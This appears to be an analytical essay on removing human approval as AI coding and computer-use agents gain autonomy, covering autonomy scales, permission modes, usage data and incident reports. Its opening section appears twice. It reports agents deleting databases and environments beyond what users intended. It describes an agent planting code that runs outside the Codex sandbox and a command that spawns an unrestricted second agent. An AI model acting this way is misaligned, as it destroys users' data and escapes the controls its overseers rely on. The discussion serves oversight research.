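# Removing the human checkpoint as AI moves from tool to autonomous agent

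## What counts as a human checkpoint, from suggestion to unsupervised operation

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to act, for example by running code, sending messages or operating a website. Most earlier products built on language models only produced text. A chatbot drafted an email and a person sent it; a code-completion tool suggested the next line and a programmer accepted or rejected it. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, describe how programming software moved from autocomplete to systems that independently navigate a codebase, edit its files and run its tests. Whoever deploys such a system must decide whether a person has to approve an action before it takes effect. Many deployments now skip that approval for at least some actions.

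Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that computer scientists have used the word "agent" in disparate ways since the 1970s and that the leading companies still define it differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition focuses on models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Read literally, OpenAI's wording requires independence, so a system that asked permission at every step would hardly qualify. That makes it awkward to compare supervised and unsupervised versions of the same system, a problem the broader definition above avoids. The broader definition covers coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's machine or servers, and computer-use agents, which operate a browser or desktop through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

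A human checkpoint is a point at which an action cannot take effect until a person has decided to let it. It is usually a permission prompt, the message in which an agent asks a person to allow one action. Software that refuses to run a deletion until someone clicks "allow" is a checkpoint in the strict sense, because the pause comes whatever the model produces. If a user only writes "ask me before you delete anything" to an agent that holds the access rights to delete, there is no strict checkpoint, because whether the agent pauses depends on how the model handles the request.

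Writers on supervision also describe a person's place relative to "the loop". A person in the loop approves each action before it happens, a person on the loop watches and may intervene, and a person out of the loop does none of these. If the person does nothing, the action is blocked when they are in the loop but goes ahead when they are on it. Liu and colleagues score supervision in nearly the same three steps in their framework, which helps companies rate the risk of agents they build for themselves.

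The difference between approving an action and vetoing it is older than AI agents. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe two modes of the Patriot missile system. In the semi-automatic mode, or management by consent, an operator must approve a launch. In the automatic mode, or management by exception, the operator has about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision. Crews typically left the system in automatic mode, and in March and April 2003 Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Cummings and colleagues link the incidents to problems in that mode. The radar was known to show false targets, and 15 seconds was too short to identify those or to establish by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. We can't tell from two losses how operators would have done in the semi-automatic mode,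 where they might have approved the same launches. But the losses show that giving an operator a veto does not guarantee a human checkpoint.

### Three scales of autonomy

Engineers were grading the division of work between people and computers long before language models. The best-known scale, which has ten levels, comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, an MIT report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. As later writers usually word the levels, the computer offers no help at level 1, lists the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. From level 7 on, the computer acts without waiting for the person. It reports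 what it did every time at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its program calls for a report at level 9. At level 10 the person can't count on any report.

The scale measures how much of a single decision the computer takes over, and then how much the person learns about it. The Patriot's two modes are levels 5 and 6. The scale doesn't account for what the decision is about or whether anyone can undo it. It also treats the job as a single task, which makes it hard to place a system that does all the reading and analysis but makes no choices.

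In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and a designer can set a different level of automation for each. A system that reads every file in a company unsupervised but changes none of them is high on the first two functions and low on the last. They also observe that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, approving a proposed action is a different job from working out what to do, and someone good at one may be poor at the other. The four levels don't show when a person gets a say during a run, and an agent that works for an hour may gather, analyse, decide and act several hundred times.

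Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, wrote with such agents in mind and built their scale on the role left to the user. They take one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, through five roles:

- As an operator, the user plans and does the research, and the agent offers search queries, summaries and code completions along the way.
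- As a collaborator, the user edits a shared plan, splits the tasks with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any moment.
- As a consultant, the user gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and does the work. The user can pause it or ask for changes but may have no way to take over.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it can't resolve, needs a password or wants a consequential action signed off.
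- As an observer, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

This scale measures how much user involvement the design calls for. Feng and colleagues put the "approver" at level four of five because the agent takes most actions without asking for approval. They count an agent that must consult its user before every action as having low autonomy. Their definition also allows the user to be another AI system, so an agent can have an approver and no human checkpoint.

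The five roles also don't account for the consequences of an agent's actions. Liu and colleagues adopt the roles but separately score other factors, including whether an action is reversible and how many people a failure would affect. Under their rules, a top score on any one dimension puts the agent in the highest risk tier. An agent whose actions are irreversible is therefore in that tier even if a person must approve every action. That caution seems right to me, but it means the tier alone doesn't show whether anyone is supervising the agent.

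## What counts as a human checkpoint, from suggestion to unsupervised operation

An AI agent is an AI system equipped with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or operating a website. Most earlier products built on language models only produced text. A chatbot drafted an email and a person sent it, or a code-completion tool suggested the next line and a programmer accepted or rejected it. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, describe how programming software moved from autocomplete to systems that navigate a codebase on their own, edit its files and run its tests. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide whether a person must approve an action before it takes effect. Many deployments now let agents take at least some actions without that approval.

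Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that computer scientists have used the word "agent" in different ways since the 1970s and that leading companies still disagree on its definition. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition describes models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Read literally, OpenAI's definition would hardly cover a system that asked permission at every step, which makes it awkward for comparing supervised and unsupervised versions of the same system. The broader definition above avoids this problem. It covers coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's machine or servers, and computer-use agents, which operate a browser or desktop through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

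A human checkpoint is a point at which an action cannot take effect until a person has decided to let it. Usually it is a permission prompt, the message in which an agent asks a person to allow one action. Strictly, only a lock in the software around the model meets this definition, such as one that refuses to run a deletion until someone clicks "allow", whatever the model produces. If a user instead writes "ask me before you delete anything" to an agent that has the access rights to delete, whether the agent pauses depends on how the model handles the request.

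Writers on supervision also describe a person's place relative to "the loop". A person in the loop approves each action before it happens. A person on the loop watches and may intervene, and a person out of the loop does neither. If the person does nothing, the action is blocked when they are in the loop and goes ahead when they are on it. Liu and colleagues, whose framework helps companies rate the risk of agents they build for themselves, score supervision on nearly the same three levels.

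The distinction between approving an action and being able to veto it predates AI agents. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes two modes of the Patriot missile system. In the semi-automatic mode, called management by consent, an operator must approve a launch. In the automatic mode, called management by exception, the operator has about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision. Crews typically left the system in automatic mode, and in March and April 2003 Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Cummings and colleagues link these friendly-fire incidents to problems in that mode. The radar was known to show false targets, and 15 seconds was too short to identify them or to confirm by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. We can't tell from two losses whether operators would have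 done better in the semi-automatic mode, since they might have approved the same launches. But the incidents show that an operator with a veto is not a checkpoint if there is too little time to check the computer's decision.

### Three scales of autonomy

Engineers were grading how people and computers divide work long before language models. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), an MIT report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. In the wording later writers usually give, the computer offers no help at level 1, lists the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes within a limited time. From level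 7 on, the computer acts without waiting for approval or a veto. At level 7 it always reports what it did, at level 8 it reports if asked, at level 9 it reports only if its program calls for it, and at level 10 the person can't count on any report.

The scale measures how much of one decision the computer takes over, and then how much the person learns about it. The Patriot's two modes are levels 5 and 6. The scale doesn't account for what the decision is about or whether anyone can undo it. It also treats the job as a single task, which makes it hard to place a system that does all the reading and analysis but makes none of the choices.

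In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and a designer can set a different level of automation for each. A system that reads every file in a company unsupervised but changes none of them is high on gathering and analysing and low on acting. They also observe that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, judging whether to approve a proposed action is a different job from working out what to do, and someone good at one may be poor at the other. An agent that works for an hour may gather, analyse, decide and act several hundred times, and the four levels don't show where in that run a person gets a say.

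Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, wrote with such agents in mind and built their scale on the role that remains for the user. They take one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, through five roles:

- As an operator, the user plans and does the research, and the agent offers search queries, summaries and code completions along the way.
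- As a collaborator, the user edits a shared plan, splits the tasks with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any moment.
- As a consultant, the user gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and does the work. The user can pause it or ask for changes but may have no way to take over.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it can't resolve, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs sign-off.
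- As an observer, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

This scale measures how much user involvement an agent's design requires, and its labels are easy to misread. Feng and colleagues place the "approver" at level four of five because the agent takes most actions without asking. They count an agent that must consult its user before every action as having low autonomy. Under their definition, the "user" may also be another AI system, so an agent can have an approver and no human checkpoint.

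The five roles also provide little information about consequences. Liu and colleagues adopt the roles but separately score dimensions such as whether an action is reversible and how many people a failure would affect. Under their rules, a top score on any one dimension puts the agent in the highest risk tier. So an agent that needs a person's approval for every action is still in that tier if its actions are irreversible. This is cautious, and probably sensible for a company deciding what controls to buy, but a reader can't tell from the tier alone whether anyone is supervising the agent.

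### Cleaning up old branches

Cleaning up a code repository is a small job that illustrates the differences. A software team keeps its code in a shared repository, which stores the files and their history. Developers work on separate lines of changes, called branches, and merge them into the main version when they are ready. Old branches accumulate, and eventually somebody asks for a clean-up.

Suppose the repository has forty branches that look old. One of them, "billing-fix", has had no changes for four months because the colleague who was writing it is on leave. No other branch contains her work, so deleting it would be a mistake. The table uses this mistake to compare five ways of doing the job.

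| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who decides | Who executes | When someone can still stop the mistaken deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | The model | The developer | The developer | Until the developer runs the command |
| Approval of each action | The agent | The developer, branch by branch | The agent | Until the developer allows that one deletion |
| Approval of a plan | The agent | The developer, once for the whole batch | The agent | Until the developer accepts the plan; after that, only by interrupting the run |
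| Review afterwards | The agent | The agent | The agent | Too late at the review, which can only lead to a repair |
| No review | The agent | The agent | The agent | Never, except by luck; the colleague finds out when she returns |

In every row, the developer has decided that old branches should be deleted. Further down the table, the AI, rather than the developer, increasingly decides whether a particular branch counts as old.

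Approving a plan can mean approving a list of specific branches or a rule for choosing them. If the plan is a list of forty names, the developer has at least had "billing-fix" on the screen. If the plan is a rule, such as "delete every branch with no changes in ninety days", the agent works out which branches it covers after the developer has agreed to it, and the developer may never see that name. Both count as approval, and a log that records only "plan approved" would not distinguish them.

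Supervision on the loop has no separate row because it can be combined with several of the existing ones. The developer might watch the deletions as they happen and stop the agent, or the agent might announce its list and wait ten minutes for an objection. In both cases, the agent deletes "billing-fix" unless someone notices in time to stop it.

The harm from reviewing an action late depends on whether the action can still be undone. An email to a customer can't be taken back once it is sent, but a deleted branch can often be restored. In Git, the system most teams use to manage code, deleting a branch removes a name that points to the work, and the work itself often survives for a while on the server or on its author's laptop. A reviewer who looks the same afternoon can probably restore "billing-fix", but once routine maintenance has cleared out the leftover work, the only copy may be gone.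 The team could also have the agent move branches to an archive for thirty days before they are destroyed. A review during those thirty days would still come before the loss, so it would give much of the protection of approval beforehand.

### Two changes that often arrive together

The table contains two changes that people discussing agents tend to treat as one. When a system moves from suggestion to approval of each action, the model starts acting instead of only advising, but the developer still decides about every branch. The move from approval to review afterwards leaves the agent's powers unchanged and removes the developer's decision beforehand.

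Sheridan and Verplank's scale combines decision and execution in a single ranking. The step from level 4 to level 5 hands over execution, and the steps from 5 to 7 hand over the decision, so a higher number alone doesn't show which has been handed over. Parasuraman and colleagues treat deciding and acting as two of four separate functions. Feng and colleagues similarly distinguish agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, from autonomy, the extent to which a design lets the agent run without its user. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback is the reverse.

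Letting an agent act and removing human approval create different risks. To act, the agent needs credentials, and credentials that can delete a stale branch can usually delete a live one. Acting also exposes it to the attacks Liu and colleagues describe, in which instructions hidden in outside content, such as a web page or a file, steer what the agent does. As long as every deletion needs approval, a person has a chance to refuse a harmful one. Removing the approval step takes away that chance, though it gives the agent no new powers.

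The changes can also occur separately in practice. A developer who pastes whatever commands a chatbot produces, without reading them, has given up the check even though the model has no tools. If an unsupervised agent does more damage than a chatbot, the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible. A fair test of the checkpoint would keep the model, its tools and its task the same and vary only the human approval.

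### Autonomy as a choice in deployment

Such a test is possible because autonomy depends largely on how someone sets a system up. Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools, computer and request the same across all five of their levels and change only the user's role. Even the most capable model available can be set up to need a person's approval for each action, while a ten-line script with almost no intelligence can run unsupervised every night, deleting every branch older than ninety days.

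The separation isn't perfect. At the approver level, the agent often has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to raise, and Feng and colleagues concede that this may be hard to do reliably. If the model classes the deletion of "billing-fix" as routine, no prompt appears, so the amount of supervision depends partly on how good the model is. Their proposed way of measuring autonomy weakens the separation further. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent passes a chosen success rate. This measures how much help the agent needs, whereas their definition concerns how much involvement its designers have built in, which can be far more or far less than it needs.

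Deployers choose the checkpoint separately from the model, and the effect of removing it is a different question from what the model can do. The "billing-fix" branch might be deleted because a developer misread a list, because an approver clicked "allow" without looking, or because an agent deleted it while nobody was watching. In each case, the colleague loses the same four-month-old work. Removing the approval step may only make such losses more frequent, or an action that no person decided on may do a different kind of harm, even when the missing files are identical.

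## How people hand work to coding and computer-use agents

Most agent products let users choose how much to approve and change that choice easily. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pressing Shift+Tab switches to the next permission mode. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, calls it normal for an engineer to switch between supervising an agent closely and letting it work almost independently a few times within one task. The decisions left to the user depend on the current mode, rules they may have saved weeks earlier and the vendor's defaults.

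### What the person still decides

In the strictest mode, the agent asks before each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked by default before writing any file or running any command in Bash, the program that passes typed commands to the computer. The person decides on every action, but only in the form the agent presents it. A single Git command can delete forty branches, so the repository clean-up might bring forty prompts or just one, with "billing-fix" in the middle of a long line.

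With a standing allow-rule, the user approves a category of commands in advance, without seeing each one. The user clicks "don't ask again" or writes a rule in a settings file, and from then on any matching command runs at once. Some categories are narrow, such as the one command that runs a project's tests, while others have almost no limit. A rule that allows any command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes or uploads files.

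When the user approves a plan, the main decision comes before the work starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the large technology company where the researchers work. The developers described drafting plans with the agent, questioning its design choices and cutting the work into pieces small enough to test. Some wrote the crucial lines themselves. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but 3% of single actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People seem to make real choices at this stage. But Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that developers later treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, which it may not be.

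An automated reviewer is a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a human approver. The person decides what to ask for and may set some of the reviewer's rules, but sees few individual actions. Claude Code's auto mode uses such a reviewer, and when it blocks an action, the agent usually finds another route or asks the user. In GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, the reviewer lets clearly safe actions through and leaves the rest for a person to approve, according to Thomas in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*. Copilot's reviewer therefore reduces the number of prompts that reach the human checkpoint, whereas Claude Code's mostly replaces the checkpoint.

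Users can also switch off every permission prompt. In Claude Code, the setting is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The equivalent in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has the alias `--yolo` and also removes the technical limits on what the agent can reach. The user still chooses the task, the machine and the credentials, and can interrupt the agent. Anthropic advises skipping permissions only in isolated environments, where a mistake can do less damage.

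In an unattended run, a person sets the goal, schedule and access beforehand and decides what to do with the result afterward, but nobody is there to interrupt the agent. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and its engineers review the finished code changes in the morning. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, warns that a scheduled routine runs with every connected credential and that, where auto mode is available, a classifier rather than a person approves its actions. If the result is unmerged code, the person's later decision is still a checkpoint on the merge, but not on anything the agent did during the run.

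Agents can also delegate to other agents. According to Soldani, Claude Code can hand work to as many as a thousand copies of itself in a single run. Osmani describes a "manager agent" that wakes when a new task arrives, assigns it to worker agents, checks and retries their work, and brings in a person only under set conditions. He calls this management by exception, the same term engineers used for the Patriot's automatic mode. But a Patriot operator could veto each launch, while in Osmani's system a person defines the exceptions in advance and the manager agent decides whether a case qualifies.

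### Purchases, messages and passwords

A computer-use agent does much of its work on other people's websites, where a click can buy something or send a message. OpenAI released an early consumer version, Operator, in January 2025. It ran in a remote browser and involved the user in three ways. It asked for confirmation before a significant step, such as placing an order or sending an email. On sensitive sites, such as email services, it required the user to keep watching and paused if the user left the page. It also handed control of the browser to the user to enter login or payment details. ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator later that year, kept all three.

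These controls vary in strength. OpenAI trained the model to ask for confirmation, so it asks only if it recognises that a step is significant. Under the watching requirement, the person can intervene but doesn't approve each step. Handing over to the user for a login is stricter, since an agent without the password can't get in alone. But once the user has signed in and handed the browser back, the agent can do most of what the account allows, subject to the other two controls.

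Newer products can skip the login step. Soldani describes Claude Code controlling a browser where the user is already signed in, and recommends keeping a separate browser profile for it. With signed-in sessions, the user doesn't have to type passwords for the agent, but also loses a moment when they would have noticed which account it was about to enter.

An agent can also act through a direct connection to an app, without using the screen. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for Codex, says that Codex will prompt the user whenever a connected tool labels an action as destructive. This check sits outside the model and relies on the tool's developer to have labelled the action correctly, rather than on the agent's judgment.

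Anthropic has moved further from asking the user to approve actions. On October 22, 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, instead of asking the user to approve each one. Under this default, a model makes much of the judgment that Operator left to users when it asked them to confirm each order or email.

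### How the defaults changed

Users of coding agents had a similar change two months earlier. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an optional research preview on March 24, 2026, according to ITmedia's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*. On August 7, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would use it by default from August 14. Users who had pinned another mode kept it, and some who had chosen a different default got a one-time prompt asking whether to switch. Auto mode stayed optional at first for Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers, but Anthropic planned to make it their default too.

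OpenAI's Codex started from a different default that relies on a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files the agent's commands can change and whether they can reach the network. In a version-controlled project, Codex by default reads files, edits them and runs commands in the project folder without asking, but it needs approval to change files elsewhere or use the network. Early versions had three presets, "suggest", "auto-edit" and "full-auto" (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model*). OpenAI later separated the limits on what the agent can access from the rules for when it must ask for approval.

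So "manual approval" covers much less in Codex than it did in Claude Code. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval, while the other 720 would have interrupted a user in manual mode. Under auto-review, OpenAI's name for its automated reviewer, only three did. The proportions depend on the work and the settings, but in this sample the sandbox removed more than nine-tenths of the possible prompts before OpenAI replaced the human reviewer.

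This kind of boundary works well when actions that cross it are likely to be dangerous. Codex keeps the folder that holds a repository's Git records read-only, so deleting the "billing-fix" branch should trigger a permission request even though the branch belongs to the project. But an agent can also cause harm without crossing the boundary. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes an agent that plants malicious code in a formatting tool installed inside the project. If the user's editor runs that tool whenever a file is saved, the code executes outside the sandbox at the next save, and Codex never has to ask permission.

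OpenAI released auto-review in April 2026 as an option, and Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default as of June, according to its documentation. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that an August update added a command-line switch, `--approve-for-me`, that turns on auto-review for a session without changing the settings file. GitHub made Copilot's version generally available on October 26. In under a year, all three companies had made it possible for a model to approve actions, but with Codex and Copilot the user or employer had to choose it.

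### What users do with the choice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the most detailed public evidence on how people use these settings. It draws on Claude Code records, which let the researchers follow whole sessions but cover only one product. It also uses a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies build on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. The API sample covers thousands of customers, but the researchers couldn't join its calls into sessions. For privacy reasons, they had Claude classify the data instead of reading it themselves.

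Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions, and in over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed.

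That may be right, but the figures have other possible explanations. The product asked for approval by default at the time, so some new users may not have found the other setting yet. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. An interruption also shows only that someone was watching at that moment, not whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns.

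Developers' accounts differ on how closely they watch agents. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted. They handed over small tasks that finished quickly, so they preferred to check the result. A year later, 57% of the 203 developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reported watching the agent's output and intervening when needed. Habits may have changed, or people may describe themselves as more watchful in a questionnaire than in an hour-long interview.

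People seem to interrupt agents mostly to steer the work. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The second figure suggests that watching the agent provides some protection. Still, a rising interruption rate is weak evidence that users are making up for the protection they gave up when they stopped approving actions.

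The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

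The API data give a wider but less certain view. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Across all calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Being "in the loop" here doesn't necessarily mean approving each action. Claude judged involvement from the surrounding text, and the researchers found that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The human-involvement figures are therefore upper bounds, although they could miss later human review in a customer's own software, which Anthropic can't see.

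The 0.8% figure is only partly reassuring. It amounts to about 8,000 actions in this sample. Because it is an average over tool calls, long coding jobs with many small, repairable edits weigh heavily in it, and a single agent that emails customers all day would barely affect it. On the other hand, many of the riskiest-looking actions were probably tests rather than real operations. The data also come from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed.

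### Differences between developers

Wu and colleagues found that how much freedom an agent gets depends more on the developer than on the task. They asked developers to rate, from 1 to 5, how independently they let agents work in each of 11 activities. Testing got a 4 or 5 from 53% of developers and planning from 34%, but the ratings within each activity spanned the whole scale. In a statistical model that separates the two sources of variation, differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%.

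Neither accounts for the remaining 70.3%. Some of it may be measurement error, and some may come from individual developers trusting agents with different things, one with tests and another with documentation. The activities are also broad. "Testing" could mean running a harmless check or loading data into a live system, so the result doesn't show that people ignore the stakes of particular actions. The sample is also limited, because the researchers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey site, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate and suspiciously fast ones. Still, the result suggests that two colleagues doing the same job with the same product may have very different checkpoints.

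Developers who granted more autonomy did not make up for it with other protections either. Wu and colleagues tested 110 combinations of an activity and a safeguard, such as restricting the agent's access, and found no significant association between autonomy and safeguards in any of them. Only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did, so a team would often have little record of who had approved what.

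### How many small grants remove a checkpoint

A developer can end up with no checkpoint without deciding to remove it. Suppose the developer with forty old branches starts with Claude Code asking her to approve everything. She first clicks "don't ask again" on the command that runs her tests. Later, tired of approving small scripts, she allows every command beginning with "python". She then gives the agent her credentials for the shared repository so that it can upload finished work, and schedules a monthly overnight clean-up. One night the agent writes a Python script that finds branches with no changes in ninety days and deletes them, including "billing-fix". No prompt appears, because the Python rule covers the script. Each of her decisions was reasonable when she made it, but she never considered whether the agent should delete branches unsupervised.

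Anthropic's figures suggest that many users have taken at least some of these steps. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for Bash commands themselves, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. 5% allowed any command outright, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect allowed any command. If they are shares of those with rules, just under a quarter of all users had done so.

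Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a Bash command. This figure combines people who removed every prompt with people who once exempted a harmless command, so it is a poor measure of how many work without approval. A better measure is the share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, which was 25%.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues detected a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users who allowed every command beginning with "python". They also found a settings file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no prompts. That user's main settings still required the agent to ask before leaving its sandbox, but the agent could use this command to start a second agent without that restriction.

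Osmani calls it "permission laundering" when people worn down by prompts give agents far wider access than the work needs. He recommends tighter boundaries and automated review. Auto mode deals with part of the problem by ignoring allow-rules broad enough to run any code, so commands those rules would have let through now go to the automated reviewer. As the new default, it also adds a check for users who had been bypassing every prompt. But the old rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A developer who goes back to manual approval for more control may find that her Python rule once again lets the agent run any script without asking.

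## The view that removing approval only makes harm more frequent

People who think that removing approval only makes harm more frequent start from cases like "billing-fix", where the loss is the same whether a person or a program deletes the branch. An agent can do only what its credentials permit, and an engineer or a script with the same credentials could do the same damage. An approver stops some of the agent's mistakes, and without one those mistakes go through too. On this view, more databases are deleted, but in ways that engineers already know how to prevent and repair.

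The best-known deletion of 2026 fits this account well. An agent wiped the database of PocketOS, a startup, with one call to its hosting company's API. According to ITPro, deletions made through the API were immediate and irreversible, while those made through the company's dashboard could be undone within 48 hours. A tired engineer's script would have had no way to undo the deletion either, and the hosting company has since added the 48-hour window to the API. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes a developer, Grigorev, who lost his website's data while using Claude Code. He responded by adding extra backups, daily restore tests and deletion protection, all of which would also help against human mistakes.

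### Who holds the view

Amazon stated this view most plainly when defending itself over an outage in December 2025. The outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. An anonymous source told the Financial Times that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", as TechTarget reports. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which it said "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". A spokesperson told The Stack that it was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

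Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in this reading. In the Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, it also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which would mean that even the frequency had not changed. But Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", though according to CNBC the reference was removed before the meeting. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error but pointed out that a person didn't. This is a fair complaint about Amazon's tone, but it is consistent with the frequency view, which predicts more errors of a familiar kind when agents act without human approval. Amazon's safeguards afterwards included mandatory peer review for production access, so it seems to have thought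 that more human review would help.

The cybersecurity advisory firm IANS comes close to this position. Its *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) attributes the PocketOS loss to human design choices, chiefly excessive access and fragile backups, rather than to "rogue AI behavior". It also warns that agents working at machine speed can immediately turn such weaknesses into large failures, a claim about the size of harm as well as its frequency.

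Others only imply the view by comparing error rates. Anthropic defends its automated reviewer by saying that it stops more dangerous commands than people do, but that comparison is enough only if the harms that get through are alike. Anthropic's engineers state the filter logic explicitly, writing that whether an action comes from an honest mistake, overeagerness or a misaligned model, "the defense is to block the action". One of their examples, adapted from an internal incident log, closely resembles the "billing-fix" case. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent searched the shared server for branches matching a pattern and issued a delete command.

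Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, call human review a "reliability backstop". They write that without it, an agent's unreliability "translates directly into failures", so an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. This is the filter argument, although they treat rare, severe failures separately.

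Two of that paper's co-authors, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect end-to-end autonomy to increase risk because it reduces "legibility and control", and they don't say that the added risk is only more frequent harm. Their essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, might seem to support that view because it stresses continuity between AI and earlier technologies and recommends ordinary controls such as limited access, auditing and circuit breakers. They also argue that when a system requires approval of every action, usually either the person approves actions without really checking them or the system loses out to a less safe competitor.

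### The arithmetic of a filter

Suppose an agent proposes n actions, each harmful with probability p, and a reviewer stops a share c of the harmful ones. The chance that any one action is harmful and gets through is p(1 − c), so the chance that it does no harm is 1 − p(1 − c). If the actions are independent, all n pass without harm with probability (1 − p(1 − c))^n. The chance of at least one harm is therefore

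1 − (1 − p(1 − c))^n

The table sets p at 1 in 1,000, a figure invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow. The two catch rates come from a test in which Anthropic gave paid testers and its automated reviewer the same dangerous commands.

| Reviewer | Chance of at least one harm in 200 actions | Chance of at least one harm in 600 actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 45.1% |
| Catches 13.6% | 15.9% | 40.5% |
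| Catches 89% | 2.2% | 6.4% |

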